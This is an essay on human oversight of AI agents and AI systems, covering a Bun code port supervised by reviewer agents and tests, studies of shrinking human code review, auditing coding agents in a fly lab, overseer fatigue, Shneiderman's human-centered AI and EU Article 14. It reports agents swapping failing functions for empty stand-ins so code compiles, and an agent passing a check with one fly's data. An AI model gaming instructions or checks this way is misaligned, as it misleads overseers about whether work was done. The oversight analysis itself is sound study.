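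The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the job took 11 days, or 264 hours. An engineer who carefully reads 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read the original once, and about 2,520 hours to read the 1,009,272 lines that the finished change added. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take that engineer more than three hours to read.

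Sumner read a good deal of the code, comparing the two versions side by side, but most of his supervision went elsewhere:

- **The rules.** He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust. The model wrote this up as a guide, which he read over.
- **A trial.** The agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files before they started on the rest.
- **The reviewers.** Two other copies of the model examined every change, with instructions to look for faults. Sumner checked whether they were catching the differences between the old and new code.
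- **The tests.** Bun already had a test suite that worked whatever language the program was in. It makes more than a million checks on each operating system. He confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. He once asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program it could run. They replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile. This followed his instruction, but it didn't require the functions to work. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours.

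Agents working in the same folder kept undoing one another's work, so he told them not to use the commands responsible. The test suite could exhaust the machine's memory, and preventing that needed more than an instruction, so he used the operating system to cap the memory each process could use. The job needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

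The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Many came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a safety check also did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so a feature that worked in test builds failed for users. An engineer who read every line might well have missed this fault.

Sumner had high control over what the program does but little over how any given line does it. Giving up control over individual lines is sensible in a translation, because the old program already defines the right behavior. Few projects have such a reference, and someone building a new product has neither an earlier version to compare with nor a million existing checks to run. Sumner was also unusually well placed to write the rules because he had built the original himself. He resembles Bainbridge's former manual operators,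 who had skills that the automated plants relied on and that later generations would lack.

### When a whole company speeds up

Most organizations can't give each project an expert who watches it day and night. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code.

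Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI itself. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also wrote less when they reviewed. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start.

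| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on more code than before, but nine times as much went through without any person reviewing it. It is less clear whether the company lost control of quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about adopting AI and set no limits on its AI spending.

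*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI projects from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80 percent for work without traces of AI. It was typically about 8 points lower for AI-written changes, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to AI's effect on review. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent.

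### Auditing, monitoring and steering

More reviewers would help with the amount of work to check, but a reviewer who looks only at the result can still miss how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on its own routine analyses. It divides oversight into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it works, and auditing after it finishes.

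Auditing caught an error that checking the final answer had missed. One task asked for the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. An agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin, but when the team examined its steps, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group. If three flies move at 4, 7 and 10 millimeters a second, their average is 7, and an agent that looked only at the second fly would also report 7. That answer would be right by luck, and the same method might give a wrong answer for the next group.

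Agents are difficult to audit because there is so much material to read. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a quiz question about which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading the messages would take about half an hour.

Monitoring adds time pressure, so the user needs a few telling signs instead of the full record. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher on the testing project checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should swing in alternation. If they don't, the analysis has gone wrong somewhere. But the graph would still look fine after some errors. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, and an agent that mixes them up will attach every label to the wrong video frame.

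Steering means setting the agent's limits and giving it guidance in advance. The scientists disagreed about how detailed their instructions should be. When the instructions were brief, the agent had to work out the method itself, and it did a little worse in one small trial. Writing detailed instructions meant the scientists had already done much of the thinking, so a user who must spell out every step keeps control but loses the labor savings she wanted.

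Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and can direct it. They use "control" only for directing the agent, a narrower sense than Shneiderman's. They say builders tend to provide pause buttons and approval requests but neglect knowledge and observation, because a button is easier to make than a readable account of the agent's work. They call oversight "nominal" when a user has the button but no means of deciding when to press it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, but the fly case is enough to show that a correct answer can hide a bad method.

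Passi and Singh conclude that builders and employers should share responsibility for oversight. Shneiderman would agree, since he asks for audit trails, safety-minded managers and outside auditors. But his principles favor smooth, quick interaction, whereas they want deliberate interruptions where a user ought to stop and think.

### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

Passi also argues, with two researchers at Hugging Face, that overseeing agents damages the abilities that overseeing requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) puts this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The claim extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to software that works on many kinds of task.

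Besides the loss of skill and knowledge that Bainbridge described, they worry that users who answer a stream of approval requests will tire and stop reading them.

AI agents add a problem that Bainbridge's operators didn't face. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user's review even worse. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers count approvals as successes and users approve work they haven't checked carefully.

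This position paper includes no experiment of its own. Its evidence that people lose skill comes from studies of other kinds of automation, users' own accounts of their flagging attention, and early work on people who write essays with AI. Nobody has yet followed overseers of agents over several years. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more is in some tension with the claim about lost skill, although users who stayed for 750 sessions may have been the attentive ones from the start.

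Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize while it is still working. They partly accept that better displays will solve the problem, but think explanations rely on the user's attention, which has already declined. This argument counts against Shneiderman's usual remedy, but not against his wider program, which includes training and management.

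Some of the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose help the overseer judge well. An agent can finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it for review, instead of asking about each step, and staff can regularly do the job without AI to keep up their skills. Other measures still work when the overseer's judgment has slipped. An organization can rotate staff and keep the person who approves the work separate from the person who benefits from it. It can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. The organization then knows which requests the reviewer should have refused, which the 93 percent approval rate does not show. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff.

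### Moving control away from single steps

The defense of Shneiderman's position is that a person can control an agent without approving its steps. She can write the specification, set the tests, limit the agent's permissions and keep the power to undo its work. Similarly, the owner of a thermostat sets a temperature and lets the thermostat turn the heating on and off.

Suppose a company has an agent pay 2,000 invoices a month. If an employee checks each one for three minutes, she spends 100 hours. Instead, she could have the bank hold any payment that is above $5,000 or goes to a new account until she approves it. If the bank holds 80 payments and she checks each for ten minutes, she spends just over 13 hours and examines the most important payments more carefully. A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, so she would also want a daily cap. A two-day delay before money leaves the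 account would let her cancel mistaken payments she finds the next morning.

She no longer controls the 1,920 individual payments, but she still controls how much money the company can lose. Whether the arrangement belongs in the upper right of Shneiderman's chart, where both automation and human control are high, depends on details that might not appear on the control panel.

| Form of control | High human control | Nominal control |
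|---|---|---|
| Specification | A separate check shows whether the agent met it | The user sees only the agent's report that it did |
| Tests | The agent can't alter them, and they cover the method where the method matters | The agent wrote them, or they check only the final figure |
| Permissions | The bank or operating system blocks forbidden actions | The limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions |
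| Undo | Someone is likely to notice a mistake while it is still reversible | The harm is done before anyone looks |
| Approving each step | Requests are rare, and the user has the time and knowledge to refuse | Requests come by the dozen |
| Off switch | Someone is watching, and stopping leaves things in a safe state | It is the user's only means of influence |

Sumner's port falls mostly in the middle column. The operating system enforced his memory limits, the tests predated the new code, and he merged the result without releasing it to all users at once. He set some permissions only by instructing the agents. That was acceptable because the agents were not trying to get around him, but it would not have been acceptable with agents like those in the Hugging Face attack.

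The software company is harder to classify. Its AI reviewers and tests may be catching what people used to catch, but approval without comment from someone with twice the usual workload is close to nominal control, even though the records show a person reviewed the code. Laws that require human oversight could have the same problem if a person's presence is enough to comply.

Writing specifications and tests also takes more knowledge than clicking "approve" on each step. The employee who writes the invoice rules has to know how fraud happens, and the biologists had to know that flies' front legs alternate. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about fading skills, the company should have her keep processing some invoices by hand, which would reduce automation slightly but keep her able to write the rules.

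## How researchers and governments have taken up the idea

In 2020, Shneiderman said he wanted to move researchers and developers from "one-dimensional thinking" about automation to his two-dimensional chart, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Many researchers have since adopted the phrase "human-centered AI", and the European Union has written human oversight into law. It is harder to show that either group adopted the chart, because the phrase and the idea of human oversight both have other sources.

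### Counting the phrase

In 2023 Shneiderman offered Google Scholar's citation figures for human-centered AI as a sign that the idea was gaining acceptance. The figures rose from 12 in 2017 to 49 in 2019, 283 in 2020, 755 in 2021 and 1,524 in 2022. They reflect the popularity of the phrase, not references to his work, since they start three years before his paper. They also miss papers that used "human-centric" or "responsible" AI instead.

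The largest jump, almost sixfold, came in 2020, the year Shneiderman's paper appeared. He probably contributed to it, but others were also promoting the phrase. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019 and has hosted a talk by Shneiderman. Wei Xu also published on human-centered AI in 2019 and now cites both Shneiderman and himself for the principle that AI should empower people, not replace them. Measuring Shneiderman's influence would require checking how many of the 1,524 discuss his chart.

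In February 2022 Shneiderman posted an article on human-centered AI to Wikipedia, and an administrator removed it as "not really notable yet". A year later he called human-centered AI "still a minority position", though one that was gaining strength through courses, degree programs, research centers, corporate commitments and government actions. Most of these show that the label is spreading, but a university can open a center for human-centered AI without taking any view on whether automation and human control are separate dimensions.

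### Reviews of the book

Human-factors specialists study how people work with machines, so they had particular reason to welcome Shneiderman's 2022 book. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) called him a "kindred spirit" within computer science and said the book echoed points the field had been making for 40 years. It praised the clear writing, the many examples, such as thermostats and spell-checkers, and the chapter of counterarguments, called the "skeptic's corner", at the end of each part.

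The review describes the chart's goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. Shneiderman's position is less simple, because he warns against too much automation or too much human control and thinks pacemakers and pianos belong outside the upper right of the chart. The reviewer does not ask whether designers can usually reach the goal.

The reviewer thought that the book is longer than it needs to be, that it cites too little recent human-factors research, and that some later chapters, such as those on investigating accidents, have little to do with AI in particular. The reviewer called all three criticisms minor, but the second is more serious. Human-factors research includes the experiments on how people recover when automation fails, and because the book cites little of it, the book's main claim rests on examples.

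Ron Baecker, another computer scientist who reviewed Shneiderman's book in 2022, recommended it to managers, researchers and students. He thought the greatest challenge remained in domains where human control is absent or people consider it impossible, because AI there must still be reliable, fair and explainable, and someone must still be accountable for it.

### What others mean by "human-centered"

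Researchers have had trouble agreeing on a definition. The works cited in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024) include Capel and Brereton's 2023 map of the field, *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, and a paper by Bingley and colleagues called *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*

Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions and extracted 78 attributes from them. He kept the 15 attributes that appeared in more than half of the definitions, then added the 11 that 15 experts rated most relevant among the rest. He then asked 120 people who work with AI to rate the importance of each of these 26 attributes from 1 to 7.

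"Human values" ranked first, with an average of 5.91. "Human control", which Pyae defines much as Shneiderman would, ranked 13th with 5.38, and opinions on it varied more than on any higher-ranked attribute. The ranking is rough, because only about half a point separates first place from 13th, and Pyae recruited respondents through social media and messaging apps, some of whom had only basic knowledge of AI. Still, the respondents evidently did not see control as central, as Shneiderman does.

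The list also has no attribute for how much work the machine does, which is the horizontal axis of Shneiderman's chart. It includes empathy and responding to users' emotions, whereas Shneiderman argues against building machines that imitate human feeling. A company could follow the list and still build a sympathetic artificial companion, where Shneiderman would prefer an appliance.

The chart has a small place even in the collaborations closest to Shneiderman. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, a 47-page paper by 26 authors led by Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow, grew out of his work with a series of conferences on human-computer interaction. Its six challenges are to make AI that serves human well-being, is responsibly designed, respects privacy, follows human-centered design principles, has appropriate governance and oversight, and respects people's cognitive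 capacities. Several match his principles, but none is to combine high automation with high human control.

Later writers who use the chart tend to treat it as a starting point. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, use it in a framework for training schoolteachers, alongside ideas from the educators Paulo Freire and John Dewey and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They argue that the two axes remove a "false choice" between banning generative AI from classrooms and handing teachers' judgment over to it. For example, a teacher could have a program draft 30 versions of a worksheet and still decide which pupil gets which. Hossain and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and leave the testing to others.

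They also want to support "human-AI collaboration" while acknowledging that Shneiderman resists calling AI a partner. Xu's 2026 handbook chapter similarly describes AI as "tool + collaborator", with people keeping the leading role and the final authority. Xu calls Shneiderman's worry about teammates valid but still adopts a weaker form of teaming. Such authors accept Shneiderman's principle that people should stay in charge but not his objection to treating AI as a partner.

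### Fifteen recommendations

Shneiderman's proposals for governance are more specific than his chart. In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, he complained that more than 400 policy documents on responsible AI had left software engineers without clear guidance on what to do today. He made 15 recommendations at three levels and reported what skeptics say about each level.

| Level | Recommendations | Skeptics' objection | His answer |
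|---|---|---|---|
| Software team | Audit trails, better workflows for machine learning, thorough testing, bias testing, explainable interfaces | Innovation is too fast for most teams to afford this | Products will be safer if teams stop releasing partially tested software |
| Organization | Committed leaders, hiring and training for safety, reports of failures and near misses, internal review boards, industry standards | Under pressure from budgets and competitors, the commitment will be "modest and fleeting" | Companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and accept independent oversight |
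| Industry | Government regulation, audits by accounting firms, insurance, campaigning groups, professional bodies and research institutes | Regulation limits innovation, and company experts dominate professional bodies | Careful regulation sped up innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency, and professional bodies can recruit more widely |

Insurance is one way the outer level could put pressure on the other two. Insurers have long required builders to meet codes for structural strength, fire and flooding, and they could refuse to cover a hospital's diagnostic program that kept no audit trail. Shneiderman also points to the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning group that got large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years, without any new law.

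Shneiderman named the US agencies that regulate drugs, aviation and road safety as models of government oversight. Their record is mixed, since Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air crash partly on poor oversight of certification. Independent review works only if the reviewer has enough expertise and enough distance from the company.

A profile in Research Features, a magazine that presents researchers' work to the public, gives two reasons why the recommendations will be hard to carry out. A self-driving car may fail even if every component passed its tests, so somebody has to review the whole system. Its makers also depend on suppliers of chips, training data and online services, which can change from one day to the next. According to the profile, researchers still need to validate each recommendation, and no industry is likely to adopt all 15. Shneiderman expects the changes to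 "take decades".

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports the skeptics' doubt about organizations. It compares AI with industries that learned from disasters, and argues that incentives routinely undermine a safety culture that rests on voluntary commitments. Older fields, it points out, have outside governance that makes safety measures enforceable. Shneiderman's scheme includes regulators, so this doesn't count against it as a whole. But if the paper is right, his three levels are not equally important. A company's review board will struggle to delay a profitable product unless someone outside can penalize the company for ignoring the board.

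### Guidelines older than the chart

Governments were asking for human control of AI before Shneiderman published his chart. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on the subject. The best known is the EU's data protection regulation of 2016, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

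In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines with seven requirements for "Trustworthy AI", and Green notes that the first is "human agency and oversight". The language closely resembles Shneiderman's "reliable, safe and trustworthy", but the guidelines came out a year before his paper, so his chart can't have influenced them. Members of the group may have known his earlier work on interfaces.

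The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, these principles treat human oversight as a way to deal with misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. This aim is narrower than Shneiderman's, since he also wants human control to help people do more.

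The documented influence is that of policy on Shneiderman. In his 2021 article, he took his ethical starting points from a report by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had sorted the principles in existing documents into eight categories, including "human control of technology". He presented his 15 recommendations as a way to put such principles into practice and did not claim to have originated the principles.

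### Article 14

The most important legal text is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. It requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, to carry out. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

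European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter oversees it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the program in a way that enables her to:

- understand its capacities and limits, for example that it ranks people with career breaks poorly, and watch for unexpected results;
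- remain aware that she may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly, so that she doesn't take a score of 80 for an 80 percent chance of success in the job;
- disregard, override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the program at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

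None of this is binding yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission sought a delay because the standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for working out the technical details, so companies would not have known exactly what to do. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

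The resemblance between Article 14 and Shneiderman's work is better described as a parallel unless someone finds that a drafter used his work. He could have influenced the article, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, after his paper. But the 2019 guidelines are a closer source for the general idea, and the article's term for relying too much on a machine, "automation bias", comes from psychologists who studied the problem in the 1990s.

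### Comprehensible, predictable and controllable

Since the 1990s Shneiderman has asked for systems that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Article 14 matches this test in part.

| Shneiderman's test | What Article 14 requires | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | The overseer can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output | Small, though Shneiderman would rather prevent confusion through the interface than explain results afterwards |
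| Predictable | The overseer can detect anomalies and "unexpected performance" | Large, because the article provides for surprises and he wants designers to remove them |
| Controllable | The overseer can ignore, override, reverse or stop the system | Moderate, because these are mostly powers to refuse and he also wants people to direct the system |

Shneiderman and Article 14 differ on predictability because of the kinds of machine involved. A photographer can predict what a camera will do when she touches the screen, but a recruiter can't predict how a program trained on thousands of past applications will rank the next one. A law that required predictability in Shneiderman's sense might exclude most machine learning from hiring. Article 14 requires only that the recruiter be able to notice odd results, which permits the program but makes her job harder.

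The recruiter can reject a ranking, but nothing in the list entitles her to make the program give less weight to the applicant's university. Shneiderman's approach would favor giving her a slider for that. He would also extend control to the people a decision affects, whereas Article 14 concerns only the staff who oversee the system. In his 2021 article, he suggested pairing explanations of rejected mortgage applications with interfaces for exploring the decision, so that an applicant could lower the amount she wants to borrow and see whether the answer changes.

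Unlike Shneiderman's three words, the article names the danger that overseers will trust the machine too much. Endsley's automation conundrum implies that a system can pass Shneiderman's test and still lead people to trust it too much.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

Green objects that laws like this assign people a task they often can't do. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Of the 41 documents he reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials have discretion to disagree, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

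The first group of rules is the easiest to evade. A bank can avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by employing a clerk to click "approve". Under some European guidance, regulators may therefore treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That can backfire when the algorithm is good. Suppose it decides 95 cases out of 100 correctly and a clerk feels obliged to overrule it 10 times to show that she is involved. Even if she finds all 5 errors, she must also overrule 5 correct decisions, so the total stays at 95.

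Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem either. In the studies Green reviews, people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, so at least two of every three matches they accepted were wrong. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They were also frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

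Green also doubts the remedies Article 14 relies on. Several studies found that explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and some found that they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, which suggests that warning a recruiter about it will protect her only a little. These findings also count against Shneiderman, because comprehensibility is the part of his test that the law follows most closely.

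In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate overruled many of their algorithm's errors. Green mentions this case and thinks better designs can help somewhat, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. Much of his evidence concerns predictions about people, and an official may not learn for years, if ever, whether she was right. Someone who sees the result at once, as a photographer does, has a better chance of learning when to overrule the machine.

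Green's second objection is that requiring a human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable, and it would stand even if oversight worked fairly well. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score, COMPAS, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because if judges may not let the score change a sentence, the court has no reason to allow it, and if they may, their discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

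The overseer can also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but his superiors had chosen to give him a tool that was nearly always wrong. Shneiderman insists that people are responsible for what machines do. That principle can be abused in the same way unless it is clear which people he means. His governance proposals help because they refer to the responsibility of organizations as well as individuals.

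### Oversight by institutions

Green wants to regulate the decision to use an algorithm, whereas most policies regulate the person who oversees it. An agency would first have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision in question and provide experimental evidence that the proposed overseers can do their job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

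His guide for the first stage is a two-by-two grid, like Shneiderman's chart, but its axes are how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much human discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, and the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |
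| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, and the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The upper right is the closest match to Shneiderman's favorite quadrant, since it combines a capable machine with work that calls for human judgment. Shneiderman asks designers to aim for this combination, while Green leaves the work to people until someone has shown that adding the machine improves their decisions. Camera designers can reasonably follow Shneiderman, because a failed experiment produces a few bad pictures. Green's caution makes more sense for courts and welfare offices, where the people harmed by a failed experiment did not choose to take part.

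Green accepts that algorithms often predict more accurately than public servants, so an agency that waits for proof may keep making worse predictions in the meantime. He limits the procedure to high-stakes uses and admits that getting the public to take part is an unsolved problem. He would also ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they are, and no design of displays and controls could overcome that objection.

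Shneiderman and Green largely agree on the need for outside scrutiny. Shneiderman's audits, insurers and regulators are institutional oversight in Green's sense, but Shneiderman describes their purpose mainly as continuous improvement, while Green wants institutions to be able to reject a system before anyone uses it.

Article 14 doesn't specify how a provider should show that people can oversee its system "effectively", and the delay leaves time to work out a method. A company that sells hiring software could plant errors in its rankings, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who review agents' work, and count how many bad rankings recruiters corrected and how many good ones they made worse. If the recruiters did no better than the software alone, a regulator would have to decide whether an override button was enough for effective oversight.
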